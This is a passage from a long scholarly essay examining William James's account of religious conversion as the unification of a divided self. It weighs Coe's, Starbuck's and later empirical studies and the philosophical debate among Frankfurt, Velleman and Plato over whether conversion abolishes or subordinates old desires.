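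James attributed Brainerd's change partly to exhaustion. He thought there were only two ways to get rid of an unwanted emotion such as fear or despair. Either an opposite emotion overpowers it, or the person becomes too tired to go on feeling it. In the second case, the new emotion can take hold while the old one has temporarily lapsed. Many converts report that the old feeling left just as the new one arrived, and James thought the leaving and the arriving were often the same event described in two ways.

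The conversion of the American revivalist Charles Finney shows how much the types overlap. Finney vowed to accept Christ that day or die trying, and went into the woods to pray. He could not pray, and was ashamed that someone might see him on his knees. He shouted that he would not leave the place for all the men on earth and all the devils in hell. Later he noticed that his anxiety about his soul had disappeared, and he tried in vain to bring it back. James uses the scene in the woods as an example of the volitional type and the lost anxiety as an example of exhaustion.

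The formula can represent both of James's ways out. An overpowering new emotion raises h until it passes the threshold. Exhaustion could work by lowering a, since a person who is too tired to care is less involved. Suppose the push stays at 0.2, which is too weak to move anyone when a = 1. If exhaustion lowers a to 0.6, the threshold falls to about 0.18, and the same push is enough. When the person recovers and a returns to 1, he is already in the new hollow. This is speculative, but if anxious effort makes a person more involved and so raises the threshold, it would explain why such effort can be self-defeating. It would also mean that giving up can complete a change without any hidden process.

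### Ripening out of sight

According to James's hypothesis of subconscious incubation, a new centre can develop outside a person's awareness and then break through when it is ready. He thought that conversion can be sudden only in people whose consciousness has a "leaky" margin, which lets in impulses, voices or visions from beyond it, and that it has to be gradual in everyone else.

James's scientific basis was a discovery "first made in 1886", which he calls the most important step forward in psychology since he began studying it. He does not say who made it. Most scholars assumed he meant Frederic Myers, the English psychical researcher whose word "subliminal" he borrowed. In *Religious Experience and the Divisible Self*, Taves (2003) argues that he meant the French psychologist Pierre Janet.

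In 1886 Janet published his experiments with a patient known as Léonie. He used hypnotic suggestion to make her keep writing as her hypnotised self after she had returned to her normal state, so that she could hold an ordinary conversation while she wrote. Earlier researchers had described people whose personalities alternated, but Janet seemed to have found two streams of consciousness running at the same time. Gurney, a colleague of Myers, obtained less dramatic results with healthy people, and the French psychologist Alfred Binet brought both kinds of evidence together in a book that James recommends.

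Taves supports her reading with other works in which James credits Janet, Gurney and Binet with showing that two such streams can coexist. On her account, Janet supplied the experiment behind the *Varieties* and Myers much of the theory. The distinction matters for conversion because the theory goes well beyond what the experiments showed.

In the simplest experiment James describes, a hypnotist tells someone to perform an odd action after waking. When the signal comes, the person does it without remembering the instruction, and makes up a reason. So an instruction can remain outside awareness and take effect later. But the hypnotist supplied the whole instruction. Incubation would require much more, because a person's scattered experiences would have to organise themselves into a new aim over months or years. James also had to generalise from hypnotic subjects and patients with hysteria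 to everybody else, which he did by presuming that the basic mechanisms of the mind are much the same in all of us.

### Coe's seventy-seven students

James turned to the American psychologist George Coe for evidence from converts themselves. In *The Spiritual Life*, Coe (1900) wanted to know why some people who seek a dramatic conversion have one while others, with the same upbringing and apparently just as sincere, do not. He studied 77 people, nearly all college students and most brought up under Methodist influence. They answered about 200 questions, and he interviewed many of them, had other people observe them, and hypnotised those who mattered most to his comparison.

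Thirty-five of the 77 people had sought a "striking" transformation, which Coe defined as a profound change that felt distinctly different from even rapid growth. Eighteen succeeded, 12 were completely disappointed, and five were partly disappointed. Coe found that feeling predominated among the successful seekers and intellect among the disappointed ones. He also compared how many had experienced automatisms, things that seem to happen by themselves, such as hearing a voice when nobody is there or laughing uncontrollably. Thirteen of the 24 people who had been through a striking change had experienced automatisms, compared with one of the 12 who had sought such a change in vain.

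The hypnotic tests gave an even clearer result. Coe found that the successful and disappointed seekers differed little in how readily they responded, but behaved differently once they had. "Passive" subjects did only what he suggested. If he closed their eyes and left them alone, they sat there indefinitely. "Spontaneous" subjects soon opened their eyes, or improvised. When he told one man that his right arm was rigid, the man tried to push it down with his left. Thirteen of the 14 successful seekers he tested were passive. Of the 12 disappointed ones, nine were spontaneous, one was passive and two were doubtful.

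Coe then combined the factors. Ten people expected a striking change, were passive, and were governed more by feeling than by intellect or will. Nine of them had the experience they expected. Eleven others expected it just as much but were spontaneous and governed more by intellect or will, and none of them had the experience.

Although these groups are tiny, chance alone would produce such a lopsided split between the successful and disappointed seekers less than once in a thousand times, even with both doubtful cases counted as passive. The bigger problem is that Coe did the hypnotising and sorting himself, with his hypothesis already in mind. One woman had been through three striking experiences but did not seem suggestible. Then she heard in a psychology class that imagining a dental operation can cause pain, and she had toothache for hours. Coe took this as settling that she was passive.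 Under his rules, a disappointed seeker who seemed equally hard to influence would have counted as spontaneous straight away.

The count of automatisms is also partly circular, because it includes visions and outbursts that occurred during the religious change itself, as well as one person's sudden, effortless loss of the tobacco habit. These are naturally more common in people whose religious change was dramatic.

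James took Coe's results as strong confirmation that sudden converts have an active subliminal self. Coe gave more weight to suggestion and expectation. A person hears about dramatic conversions for years, goes forward at an emotional meeting, and the leader tells him he is saved. If he is passively suggestible, he has the experience he has learned to expect. This explanation requires a vivid idea of conversion and a receptive temperament, but it doesn't require a new aim to have been developing subconsciously.

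Another of Coe's findings fits James's account poorly. If a sudden conversion releases the tension of a badly divided self, the people who had one should have been more troubled beforehand than those who sought one and were disappointed. Yet sorrow for specific sins was about equally common in both groups, reported by five of the 24 sudden converts and three of the 13 disappointed seekers. This is a narrow measure of division, and it would have missed Tolstoy's kind of despair, but it gives no sign that greater conflict produced the more dramatic change.

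The disappointed seekers also give reason to doubt that self-surrender is enough to produce a conversion. As far as Coe could tell, they had surrendered their wills just as the others had, but they felt no change. Converts' stories make surrender look more effective than it is, because people who surrendered and felt no change had no conversion to write about. Most of the disappointed seekers still became actively religious. Coe concluded that temperament and expectation determine the emotional form of a conversion, which he compared to a man's clothes, but not its moral substance.

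### What would count against incubation

Nobody observes incubation directly. James infers it from the suddenness of the result, but suddenness alone is poor evidence, because in the formula a push that grows slowly and in full view can also produce a jump. The man who fell out of love, one of James's main illustrations, says he knew all along that the woman was unfit to be his wife, and that his conscience despised him for his weakness. The attitude that took over that morning had been conscious for two years, so at most the shift in the balance was hidden.

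James had considered another possibility in an earlier book, *The Principles of Psychology*. As Taves notes, he suggested there that people may perform habitual actions consciously, but so quickly and inattentively that they don't remember them. Converts might do the same with their doubts and hopes. Jouffroy, who lost his faith in a single night, wrote that the change had long been going on in silence and that it was too dreadful for him to admit to himself. This sounds more like avoiding a thought than being unaware of it.

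James concedes that incubation does not easily explain every case. One of his exceptions is Stephen Bradley, an American who was lying in bed, feeling indifferent to religion, when his heart began to race and he felt filled with the Holy Spirit. But Bradley's earlier experiences seem to be enough preparation for incubation. He had seen a vision of Christ at 14, newly converted neighbours had been asking him whether he had religion, and he had just heard two terrifying sermons on the Last Judgement. James gives no rule for deciding in advance which cases the hypothesis covers, so he can always treat a case that does not fit as an exception.

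A fair test would have to begin before anyone converts. Researchers could follow a large group of people attending the same meetings, ask them to keep diaries, and measure their reactions to religious ideas without relying on what they say about themselves. If incubation is real, those who later convert suddenly should respond more and more strongly to the new aim on these indirect measures while their diaries still show no interest in it. If their diaries often mention the new aim, they were conscious of it and later forgot. If neither the diaries nor the indirect measures distinguish future converts from everyone else until the night of the conversion, that would count against incubation and make the meeting itself the likelier cause.

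## What happens to the aims that lose

James's definition of conversion covers both a man who has stopped wanting to drink and a man who wants to drink every evening but refuses, as long as each has made a new life his centre and feels better for it. The two may look the same from outside, since neither drinks. The definition does not specify what happened to the old desire, and there are at least four possibilities.

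| What becomes of the old desire | Does the convert still feel it? | Does it still affect what the convert does? |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears | No | No |
| The convert holds it down | Yes, sometimes strongly | Only when control fails |
| It keeps a subordinate place | Yes | Yes, within limits set by the new aim |
| It fits together with the new aim | Yes | Yes, and the two seldom conflict |

If the losing desire disappears or the convert holds it down, the result is dominance, in which one aim controls action. If several aims survive and fit together, the result is integration. If the losing desire keeps a subordinate place, the result falls between the two, and is closer to integration the more that desire still shapes the person's life.

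### Desires that vanish

S. H. Hadley was a homeless drunkard in New York who had pawned or sold everything that would buy a drink. One Tuesday evening, after four nights of delirium tremens, he was sitting in a Harlem saloon when he seemed to feel a great presence. He walked up to the bar, pounded it with his fist and said he would never drink again. Then he went to the nearest police station and had himself locked up so he could keep his promise. The following Sunday he knelt among other drunkards at a rescue mission and prayed, and by his own account he never wanted whiskey again.

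Hadley's story contains two of the four fates, a few days apart. On Tuesday he suppressed his desire to drink, helped by being locked in a cell, and he says that from Sunday on the desire was gone. People at the mission where he later worked with other drunkards could see that he stayed sober, but only he knew whether he still wanted a drink.

James gives Colonel James Gardiner, an eighteenth-century Scottish officer, as the classic case of a man cured of sexual temptation in a single hour. Gardiner said he had thought only a shot through the head could cure him, but that the desire then left him as completely as if he were a baby and never came back. This is weaker evidence than Hadley's, because James took it from a religious biography that printed what Gardiner's friends remembered him saying.

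Horace Fletcher, an American writer on self-improvement, gave a fuller account of losing an old habit, in his case anger and worry. A friend told him that the Japanese got rid of both through Buddhist discipline. Fletcher woke the next morning thinking that if he could get rid of them, he didn't need to have them at all, and they went away. He then travelled more than ten thousand miles by rail without getting irritated at the same porters, waiters and book agents who used to annoy him. When a hotel porter brought his baggage too late for a train, Fletcher paid him and said he was sorry the man had had so much trouble.

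Fletcher's account is useful because he kept meeting the old triggers and noticed no response. He also admits that he was on guard for the first few weeks and took some months to feel secure. He may have begun by suppressing his anger and stopped only when there was none left to suppress. But he was promoting a method, and nobody checked his account with the porters.

A desire may still exist even if the person no longer feels it. Starbuck suggested that in such people the brain centres for spiritual life are cut off from the lower ones. One of his respondents wrote that temptations still came from outside but that nothing within responded to them. Another described a wall of brass that kept Satan's darts out. On Starbuck's theory, the old desire would survive in the lower centres and might return if the two were reconnected. James agreed that the brain must be capable of such exclusions.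 He also thought these sudden cures looked very much like the cures of drunkenness that hypnotists had reported, and he described the changes made by hypnotism as only "relatively stable".

### Desires that stay

James writes that the verse Augustine read in the garden ended his inner conflict forever. But in the tenth book of the *Confessions*, which he wrote more than ten years after that reading, Augustine admits that sexual images remain in his memory. They have little power over him while he is awake, but in dreams he takes pleasure in them and even consents to them. He asks God to finish healing him.

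Bunyan had to hold down his love for his family, a better impulse than lust. He spent twelve years in prison for his religious nonconformity, and wrote that parting from his wife and children was like "the pulling of my flesh from my bones". He worried most about his blind child, who would have to beg and go cold, when he could hardly bear to let the wind blow on her. He left them all to God anyway. His love for them did not decide what he did, but it remained as strong as before. James usually describes conversion as a victory of higher impulses over lower ones, which does not fit this case.

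Bunyan and Tolstoy also kept some of their old sadness after their slow recoveries. Tolstoy took two years to decide that the trouble lay in the life of his own class and not in life itself. Bunyan's peace could come and go twenty times a day before it settled. James says that each man found a good that "broke the effective edge of his sadness", but that the sadness remained as a minor part of the faith that overcame it.

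Tolstoy's view of the world's evils, which had once brought him close to suicide, did not soften after his conversion. He used it in his later books, which mercilessly attack fashionable society, empire and the church. This is subordination of his sadness to his faith, but it is close to integration, because his faith and his disgust with the world mostly supported the same aims.

Augustine's eloquence is a clearer example of aims fitting together. He gave up teaching rhetoric soon after the scene in the garden, but as a bishop he preached for decades, and in *On Christian Doctrine* he argued that Christians should use eloquence to serve the truth. The ambition behind the skill was harder to fit into his Christian life, and in the same tenth book he confesses that he still enjoys praise more than he should.

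So Augustine's lust, eloquence and love of praise each met a different fate, or at least reached a different stage. He can be called unified in the sense that he no longer wavered about which life to lead, but that doesn't mean his rival desires were gone.

### Subordination or abolition

James never decided whether the losing aims keep a lesser place or disappear. In the eighth lecture he writes of "right subordination", which leaves the lower impulses a place. Three pages later he describes higher wishes that break out and "quell the lower tendencies forever". In the lectures on saintliness he goes further, and cites Hadley and Gardiner as proof that a convert's lower temptations can be completely annulled.

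James criticizes people who achieve unity by making a smaller world for themselves and shutting all disorder out of it. One of his examples is Louis of Gonzaga, a sixteenth-century Jesuit saint who vowed himself to chastity at the age of ten and disliked being alone even with his own mother. "A mind too narrow has room but for one kind of affection," James writes, and when the love of God takes over such a mind, it drives out every human love. Gonzaga's old desires may have seemed dead only because he avoided most situations that could arouse them.

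James seems to say that conversion abolishes the losing desires when he wants to show that it is a real change, and that it subordinates them when he describes a character he admires. If conversion abolishes desires, a convert should have fewer aims than before. If it subordinates them, the convert should have about as many aims but less trouble choosing between them. James's image of a many-sided solid fits only the view that conversion abolishes desires.

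### Starbuck's hundred church members

At the end of the tenth lecture, James gives the only statistics he knew of on how long conversions last. A Miss Johnston had collected them for Starbuck from 100 members of evangelical churches, more than half of them Methodists. Among them, 93% of the women and 77% of the men had backslid in some way, but only 6% had relapsed from the faith their conversion confirmed. For most of the others, backsliding meant their feelings had cooled for a time.

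The high figures for lapses are believable, because church members had no obvious reason to invent them, although a strict member might have counted one lukewarm week as a lapse. The figures also raise a difficulty for James, who had identified a person's centre by how much excitement it aroused, because commitment seems to last longer than excitement. Most of these people had become less enthusiastic but kept their allegiance. Starbuck concluded that converts "tend to feel themselves identified with" the religious life however far their enthusiasm declines.

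The 6% is much less informative, because people who had left religion for good would rarely appear in a survey of church members. Suppose 200 people convert and 100 of them later leave their churches. A researcher then surveys the 100 who stayed and finds that six have had a relapse of faith. She reports 6%, but 106 of the original 200, or 53%, have lapsed. The number of leavers missing from Starbuck's figure is unknown.

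James adds that all the more striking conversions he quoted turned out to be permanent. But he took most of them from memoirs and testimonies, which people tend to write while they are still converted. He also thought permanence was not the main thing, since even a brief conversion shows a person how high he can rise. That may be true, but it doesn't bear on whether the old aims come back.

The survey also relied entirely on members' self-reports, and the answers James reports concern faith and fervour. A convert could keep both and still fight the same craving every night. To find out whether conversion ends such conflicts, someone would have to measure them before and after people converted, and keep track of those who left.

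### Frankfurt's outlaws

Starbuck's word "identified" later became a technical term in philosophy. Harry Frankfurt used it to explain how a person can be whole while still having conflicting desires. *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) sets out the first three steps below, and the last two come from his other writings.

1. People can stand back from their own desires and approve or disapprove of them.
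2. Having a desire does not in itself give a person any reason to act on it. A father who feels a sudden, inexplicable urge to shoot the son he loves has no reason at all to pull the trigger, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh.
3. A person who accepts a desire gives it some place, perhaps a very low one, among his priorities. If he rejects it, he gives it no place.
4. Someone who has opposed desires and has not taken a side is himself divided, so whatever he does will defeat part of him.
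5. Once he takes a side, the conflict is between him and the desire he has rejected. He is now "wholehearted", even if that desire is as strong as ever.

Frankfurt describes rejected desires as "outlawed and disenfranchised". They may still win by sheer force, but then they rule like a tyrant, without authority.

By this standard, Hadley was already wholehearted in his police cell, though he still had the craving, and Augustine was wholehearted despite his dreams. On Frankfurt's account, James can therefore call converts unified without claiming that any of their desires have been eliminated. The third step also allows for "right subordination", since a person can accept a desire and rank it low. Bunyan, for example, could put God first without rejecting his love for his daughter.

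This kind of unity consists in the stand a person takes, which may not by itself control much of what the person does. A man who gets drunk every Saturday and sincerely repudiates his drinking every Sunday could be wholehearted. James would be unlikely to call him converted, and Frankfurt would say that his will is not free on Saturdays, because he is moved by a desire he does not want to be moved by.

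### Velleman and the Rat Man

The philosopher David Velleman doubts that disowning a desire is healthy. In *Identification and Identity* (2002), he builds his case on the Rat Man, a patient of Sigmund Freud's who loved his father desperately and also hated him. The patient would do something and then undo it, or think a thought and then contradict it. Freud traced these symptoms to a personality that had split into a loving part and a hating part.

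Velleman argues that Freud's patient the Rat Man became ill because of how he responded to his ambivalence towards his father, and not because of the ambivalence itself, as Frankfurt's description of ambivalence as a disease of the will would suggest. Almost everyone has some hostility towards the parents they love, he argues, and most people do not become ill from it. The Rat Man insisted that his thoughts of harm coming to his father were foreign to him, and that they were mere "trains of thought" and not wishes. He turned the hostile feelings on other people, including Freud, and on himself. Because he kept his hatred apart from his love, the love could not soften it, and both stayed at full strength.

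Frankfurt recommends, as a cure, separating the competing desires and expelling one of them as an outlaw. Velleman points out that the Rat Man had done just that. He thinks it made the Rat Man ill, and that the Rat Man should have accepted his hostility as part of himself. Velleman suspects that people like the ideal of wholeheartedness because their own mixed feelings frighten them, and because they find it comforting to think that love is safe from hatred.

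Frankfurt replied that the Rat Man did not need to hide his hatred from himself. In a passage quoted in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* (Brunning 2015), he says that the patient only had to take a decisive stand against the hatred and behind the love, and could have kept dealing openly with his hostile feelings. On this view, the Rat Man repressed his hatred, which is different from rejecting it. Davenport (2015) defends Frankfurt along similar lines in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*. He concedes that Frankfurt is unclear about how repression differs from wholeheartedness, but thinks that a sharper distinction between emotions and the will can explain the difference. A man may knowingly feel hatred while his will is entirely opposed to it.

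Velleman anticipated part of this answer. He grants that Frankfurt never recommends repression, but he doubts that conscious rejection would have done the Rat Man much more good. We can't tell from the case history whether Velleman is right, because the Rat Man never tried conscious rejection.

Velleman's objection has real force if Frankfurt thinks wholeheartedness requires a person to treat the losing desire as no part of himself, but it largely misses if wholeheartedness only requires taking a side. Frankfurt makes the weaker claim in his reply about the Rat Man and the stronger one when he talks of outlaws and expulsion. Augustine decided between his two wills while counting both as his own, and he went on describing the old one in detail for the rest of the book. That looks healthier than what the Rat Man did.

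Some mixed feelings may be worth keeping. Lippitt, in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that one important kind of forgiveness, of oneself as well as of others, inherently involves ambivalence that wholeheartedness cannot easily accommodate. A convert who forgives himself for years of cruelty presumably should not feel entirely at peace about them. Davenport finds the objection from forgiveness harder to answer than the one about the Rat Man, and allows that the best self-government people can reach may involve deeply mixed feelings about themselves.

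Brunning agrees with Velleman that the trouble usually comes from how people respond to ambivalence. But he makes an exception for what he calls obstructive ambivalence, which damages a person's ability to be moved by his desires and so to make decisions. The exception matters for James because the divided selves he describes are mostly people who could not act on what they wanted most. Alline, for example, kept organising parties he dreaded. Telling him to accept his mixed feelings would have been poor advice if he had then gone on organising them.

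### Plato's tyrannical man

More than two thousand years before James, Plato described a man whose soul is disordered even though a single desire rules it. In the ninth book of the *Republic*, that man is the tyrannical man, and the desire is lust. His other appetites feed it, and it destroys or drives out any decent belief or sense of shame he has left. He spends his money, then borrows, then cheats and robs his parents. Plato says he now does awake what he used to do only in dreams.

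One passion completely rules Plato's tyrannical man, yet his soul, taken as a whole, hardly ever does what it wants and is always needy, frightened and full of regret. So dominance by one passion does not make a soul well ordered. In the well-ordered soul Plato describes, reason rules because it knows what is worth having, and the other parts accept its rule and still get what they properly need.

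A defender of James could answer that lust is a bad choice of ruling aim, because indulging it makes it stronger. The young man in Foster's story, who lost his estates and died a miser, shows no such chaos, since he followed one plan for decades and succeeded in it.

In the eighth book of the Republic, Plato describes a miser who values money above everything else and suppresses his other appetites because he fears what they would cost him. Plato says such a man is two men, not one, although his better desires usually prevail over his worse ones. The worse ones, according to Plato, show when the man is the guardian of an orphan and can cheat without being caught. Nobody recorded how Foster's miser behaved when he could safely indulge himself, so the story doesn't show whether his other desires had disappeared or were only suppressed.

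The tyrannical man would also fail Frankfurt's test, at least while he has regrets, but a tyrant with no regrets might pass it. Frankfurt, like James, describes a form that a person's will can take whatever it is set on. Plato would not have accepted this, because he thought a soul with the wrong ruler cannot be in order, however settled it feels.

### Conflicts that continue in the telling

Most of what anyone knows about converts' old desires comes from the stories converts tell. The American anthropologist Peter Stromberg studied these stories in *Language and Self-Transformation* (1993) and came to think that much of conversion happens through telling them. According to Sremac's summary in *Conversion and the Real* (2016), Stromberg doubts that a conversion story is a reliable history. He treats it as a kind of ritual that the convert performs in the present, and he thinks each performance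 is part of a continuing effort to resolve deep conflicts and mixed feelings that the conversion did not end.

He explains the effect by how converts combine two kinds of language. Canonical language is the vocabulary a religious community shares and does not question. Metaphorical language is unfamiliar wording for something the speaker cannot yet state plainly. When converts testify, they connect the shared words to details of their own lives, which lets them express desires they could not express before. As a hypothetical example, a man who could never admit that he wanted his father's care may speak freely, and with tears, about the love of his heavenly Father. He still has the wish, but now he has a way to express it, and every time he tells the story he becomes more committed to the faith that provides the words.

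If Stromberg is right, a convert has to keep working to stay unified, unlike James's block, which stays where it falls after the lever is gone.

One weakness of this view is that churches ask people to testify. A convert with no conflict left would tell the story as often as a troubled one, so repetition alone is weak evidence that the conflict continues. Sremac also stresses that researchers can never observe the experience of conversion, only the account a person gives of it later. This is a problem for Stromberg as well as James, because such an account can hardly show, on its own, whether the conflict ended or survived. Stromberg could answer that he is studying the telling, which he does observe, but he still has to interpret it, and another listener might hear only a happy man describing an unhappy past.

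The best reply to Stromberg accepts most of what he says. Sremac reports that the sociologists Clifford Staples and Armand Mauss also see language as the main means of conversion, but they describe it as a tool with which converts actually transform themselves. Someone who stays fit by running every morning is fit, even though they would lose that fitness if they stopped. Similarly, a person who keeps an old conflict quiet by retelling a story may be as unified as most people ever get. James would then have been right that there is a new centre, but wrong about what keeps it in place.

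Researchers should be able to find out which view is right by following converts who stop telling their conversion stories, perhaps because they have moved to a town where nobody asks. If their old conflicts return, telling the stories was suppressing them. Hadley's case can't test this, because he went to work at a mission for drunkards, where he had every reason to keep telling his story.

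## Whether converts become more unified

If James was right, converts should have been more divided than other people before they converted, and less divided afterwards. Many psychologists quote his definition, but most then measure something else, such as happiness or personality. In *Spiritual Conversion*, Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) turned the definition into hypotheses and tested them on students.

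They expected converts to start with a "divided" self and finish with a "unified" one. A student with a divided self would feel bad about himself, feel unequal to life's demands, and lack a coherent identity. Only the lack of coherence is division in James's sense. The two feelings are closer to what his definition calls "inferior" and "unhappy", and a person can be both without having conflicting aims.

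Zinnbauer and Pargament screened 695 students in introductory psychology courses at a state university in the American Midwest and ended up with 130, all of them Christians who considered themselves religious, with an average age of 19. Forty said they had experienced a conversion to God, Jesus or another higher power in the past two years. Another 40 had become more religious over the same period without a conversion, and 50 had not changed. The researchers left out ten converts who had also switched denomination, in order to study a change in the self rather than a change of group.

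Everyone answered the questions about the self twice, once for the present and once from memory. Students whose religion had changed recalled what they had been like six months before the change, and the others recalled what they had been like six months before the study.

### The same gain without a conversion

The table shows the average scores for the remembered past and the present. On all four scales, a lower score means a stronger sense of the quality named.

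| Scale | Converts | More religious, no conversion | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identity (feeling coherent and integrated) | 9.65 → 6.52 | 9.25 → 6.12 | 7.92 → 7.44 |
| Self-esteem | 15.30 → 9.68 | 14.75 → 9.62 | 12.70 → 11.76 |
| Self-confidence | 19.75 → 13.72 | 18.15 → 12.78 | 15.72 → 14.06 |
| Self-reliance | 13.38 → 13.55 | 12.45 → 11.92 | 13.62 → 12.92 |

Only the self-identity scale bears on unity. The converts' average fell by 3.13 points, indicating greater coherence. This is a large change, slightly more than one standard deviation of the remembered scores. But the average also fell by 3.13 among students who had become more religious without a conversion, and by only 0.48 among unchanged students. The gain in coherence was therefore associated with becoming more religious, whether or not a student had a conversion.

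The other results follow the same pattern. Both groups whose religion had changed remembered more stress than the unchanged students, although they did not report more stressful events. The two groups reported about the same growth in spiritual experiences, such as feeling close to God. Converts were no more likely than anyone else to say they had been looking for a radical change. They differed from the gradual group only in how much they thought their lives had changed, which converts rated at 48 out of a possible 56 and the gradual group at 45.

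Self-reliance hardly changed in any group. Zinnbauer and Pargament had expected it to rise along with confidence, but Starbuck and James might not have. If conversion involves self-surrender, a convert could well become more confident without feeling more self-reliant.

Zinnbauer and Pargament offer several explanations for why converts did not differ from the gradual group. With 40 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference, such as a true gap of one point on the self-identity scale. The questionnaires may also not have been sensitive enough. The simplest explanation, in their view, is that both groups ended up in the same state, but the converts got there faster. Or the two groups may have changed in the same way and only used the word "conversion" differently.

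Their interviews support the point about words. One convert accepted Christ after a friend had explained Christianity to her many times. She said that some people have an awakening and start a whole new life, but she didn't think she had, because she already had many Christian qualities. Another convert frightened himself by reading the Book of Revelation and accepted Christ the next day to avoid going to hell. Among the students who did not call themselves converts, one man said his change came suddenly, when a friend on his school track team died. A woman in the same group remembered feeling that she "wasn't as whole as I could be".

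James would probably have counted that woman as a convert, since her words are closer to his definition than anything the frightened reader of Revelation said. If many students in the gradual group were like her, the study compared some of James's converts with others, and he would have predicted the equal gains. Those gains still count against the popular idea that a dramatic turning point unifies people more than slow growth does.

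The study had no comparison group of students who had changed in some way unrelated to religion. James thought that love or ambition could unify a person just as well, so a student who had fallen in love or settled on a career might have shown the same gain. The self-identity scale also doesn't measure conflict between aims. James's camping President might feel coherent both in the woods and at his desk, even though his aims differ in the two places. Self-esteem, confidence and identity rose in the same two groups, so the identity scores may partly reflect students feeling better about themselves in general.

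### A worse self, remembered

Every "before" score in the study came from memory, and there are good reasons to think converts remember their old selves as worse than they were. Zinnbauer and Pargament cite the sociologist James Beckford, who argued that converts' accounts are skilled performances that fit their group's official view of conversion. This is close to Stromberg's view of the conversion story as a ritual. Beckford's argument applies to questionnaires too, since a student who tells people he used to be lost is likely to describe his past self the same way on a questionnaire.

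About two-thirds of the converts' greater gain in self-identity depends on how they remember the past. They gained 2.65 points more than the unchanged students (3.13 against 0.48). Of this, 1.73 points come from remembering a worse start (9.65 against 7.92, where lower scores mean more coherence), and 0.92 from rating themselves as more coherent now (6.52 against 7.44). For the gradual group, memory accounts for half of the greater gain. The present-day difference does not depend on memory, but nobody knows whether it existed before the students became more religious.

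The groups also looked back over different lengths of time. A convert might have been comparing himself with how he was two and a half years earlier, when he may still have been at school. The unchanged students had only six months to mature, so some of the converts' extra gain could be ordinary maturing. This makes it harder to use these figures to support James, because he and Starbuck thought that conversion resembled ordinary adolescent development.

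Zinnbauer and Pargament point out that measuring people both before and after they convert also has a problem, called response shift. A person's standard of judgement may change between the two measurements. In their example, a new executive rates herself an average leader, then takes a course, learns what good leadership involves, and realises she had been below average. Afterwards she again rates herself as average or slightly better, so her two ratings hardly differ even though she has improved.

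The same thing could happen with unity. Suppose a student rates her coherence at 6 out of 10 in January, converts in June, and gives herself 6 again in December, but now thinks she was really a 3 in January. Her ratings at the time show no change, but she now believes she gained three points. Perhaps conversion taught her what a coherent life is like, or she has learned to tell a story in which her old life was incoherent.

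Zinnbauer and Pargament cite studies of training in which ratings from memory agreed better with objective measures of improvement than ratings made at the time. This is a fair defence of their method, but it only partly applies to conversion. Researchers can check what an executive has learned by testing her knowledge of leadership before and after the course. They have no comparable test of unity, so they can't tell which of the student's two ratings for January was accurate.

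### Turmoil or a search for truth

James's account also requires some inner trouble before conversion. In a 1982 study, the Israeli psychologist Chana Ullman asked whether that trouble was emotional or intellectual. She compared 40 converts to Judaism, Catholicism, the Baha'i faith or the Hare Krishna movement with 30 religious people of similar age who had not converted. The study's abstract appears in the National Study of Youth and Religion's *Religious Conversion and Switching*.

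Ullman found that converts had spent no more of their adolescence than non-converts asking religious and philosophical questions, and were no less able to tolerate uncertainty. The first result, and perhaps the second, counts against the idea that conversion is mainly a search for truth. The emotional differences were much clearer. Converts described their parents far more negatively, had more often grown up without a father, and reported more traumatic events and a less happy childhood. In interviews about the two years before conversion, they mentioned personal stress more often than a quest for answers.

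Ullman collected these accounts after the conversions, so a convert's low opinion of his parents may have been part of his new story about the past. She did not measure unity. The closest she came was to rate converts' present beliefs as more "impermeable", meaning less open to revision. Impermeable beliefs might help keep a new centre in place, but a person can hold a fixed creed and still be torn about how to live.

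In *The Transformed Self*, Ullman (1989) later proposed a different explanation of the relief that converts feel. She quotes James's definition and argues that, for most of the converts she studied, "religious realities" meant a figure they believed to be infallible, who promised them unconditional love and protection. In her account, attachment to this figure relieves a self threatened by painful emotions, even if it resolves no conflict between aims. A lonely person whose aims never clashed could convert for this reason. Hadley, who felt a great presence in a Harlem saloon, would fit either theory.

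Some evidence from the Czech Republic, one of the most secular countries in the world, fits Ullman's explanation better than James's. If relief comes from feeling loved and protected, converts who feel far from God should get less of it. Malinakova, Tavel and colleagues (2020), in *Religiosity and Mental Health*, surveyed a national sample of 1,795 people, of whom 60 had experienced a conversion. Compared with firmly non-religious people, converts had 2.7 times the odds of scoring high for psychological distress, and converts who saw God as distant had four times the odds. Converts who saw God as close did not differ reliably from the non-religious group in overall distress.

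The survey measured everyone only once, so distress may have led people to convert, or made God seem distant, or both. Seventy per cent of the converts said a difficult situation had played a part in their conversion. Malinakova and colleagues measured distress and anxiety about close relationships, but not unity.

Other converts seem to go through a struggle and get no relief at the end. Science on Religion's *The varieties of religious conversion* (2015) describes how the psychologist Peter Halama sorted converts into five types by their answers to a questionnaire. People of one type had struggled for a long time to become religious, felt mostly negative emotions while converting, and felt no relief afterwards. They resemble James's divided selves at the beginning but not at the end. People of another type, whose faith intensified suddenly, had typically grown up in a supportive family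 and already knew the religion, which makes it doubtful that a sudden change needs a troubled past.

To find out whether turmoil comes first, researchers have to question people before they know they will convert. *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, by Hui, Cheung and colleagues, followed 455 Chinese participants, recruited mainly in Hong Kong and Macau, who were not Protestant Christians at the start. Over about three years, 46 of them became Protestant Christians, almost all of whom had previously had no religion.

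At the start, future converts looked much like everyone else. Personality, values, stressful life events, symptoms of distress and having religious friends did not predict conversion. Future converts were somewhat more anxious than a matched group of people who stayed non-religious, but this was one of many comparisons and only just passed the usual statistical threshold. The one clear predictor was the belief that there is only one true religion. People who held it had about 19 times the odds of converting. They may already have been leaning towards Christianity, and if so, they were doing it consciously, which does not require the hidden incubation James described.

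These results weaken the claim that converts are unusually troubled people, but they don't rule out a crisis shortly before conversion. Hui and colleagues measured distress near the start of the study, so someone who was content then might have been desperate a year later. They also mention a study by the psychologist Lee Kirkpatrick in which women who were anxious in their relationships were more likely to convert over the next four years, while men showed no such pattern. None of this research measured whether future converts had conflicting aims, so it is a much better test of James's claim that they were unhappy than of his claim that they were divided.

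### Why traits are the wrong place to look

Much of the research on how converts change has used the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and neuroticism (the tendency to feel negative emotions). Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the field in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* and concluded that the effect of conversion depends on the level of personality. Conversion seems to have very little effect on basic traits and temperament, but it can profoundly affect people's goals, feelings, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life means.

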